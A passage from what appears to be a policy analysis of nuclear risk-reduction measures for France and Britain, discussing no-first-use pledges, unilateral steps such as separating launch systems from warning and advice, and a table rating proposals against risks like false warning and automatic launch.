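Other states might not believe a French promise of no first use, since nobody can verify it and a government could drop it in a crisis. The promise would also have major disadvantages for France, because it would rule out a nuclear warning in response to a conventional attack. Forward deterrence would then lose much of its appeal to partners who fear a Russian conventional attack.

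### What France and Britain could do alone

France and Britain need no one's permission to grade their software, adopt internal risk ceilings, order independent reviews, separate launch systems from warning and advice, renounce nuclear-armed drones, or rule out launch on warning. Either could also promise no first use without a partner, but France would have to rewrite its doctrine and Britain would have to consult NATO. A P5 statement, crisis channels and rules of conduct at sea all require at least one other state to take part.

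The table assumes that governments carry out each proposal in good faith.

| Proposal | False warning | Skewed advice | Unauthorised or automatic launch | Fear for the survival of forces | Could France or Britain act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5 statement and crisis channels | Partly, if someone calls in time | No | Partly, through a promise | Partly, if rivals explain their actions | No |
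| Limits graded by risk | Yes | Partly: conventional systems may escape | Yes | No | Yes |
| Numerical ceiling | Partly: shared faults are hard to measure | Partly: human judgement is hard to measure | Yes | No | Yes, as an internal target |
| SIPRI's rules of conduct | No | No | No | Partly, in known places | No |
| National fail-safe reviews | Yes | Partly, if they include conventional intelligence | Yes | No | Yes |
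| Geneva framework | Yes, through a second source | Partly, through a second source | Yes, through the air gap | Partly, if states stop cyberattacks | Yes, for the national measures |
| Ban in named functions | Only if it covers warning | Only if it covers advice | Yes, if automatic | No | Yes, as a national pledge |
| No-first-use | Partly, if the adversary believes it | No | No | Partly, if the adversary believes it | Yes, but at a high cost to France |
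| Lower alert or no launch on warning | Yes | Partly, by allowing time to check | Partly, if crews need more steps to fire | Partly, but slower forces may feel exposed | Yes |
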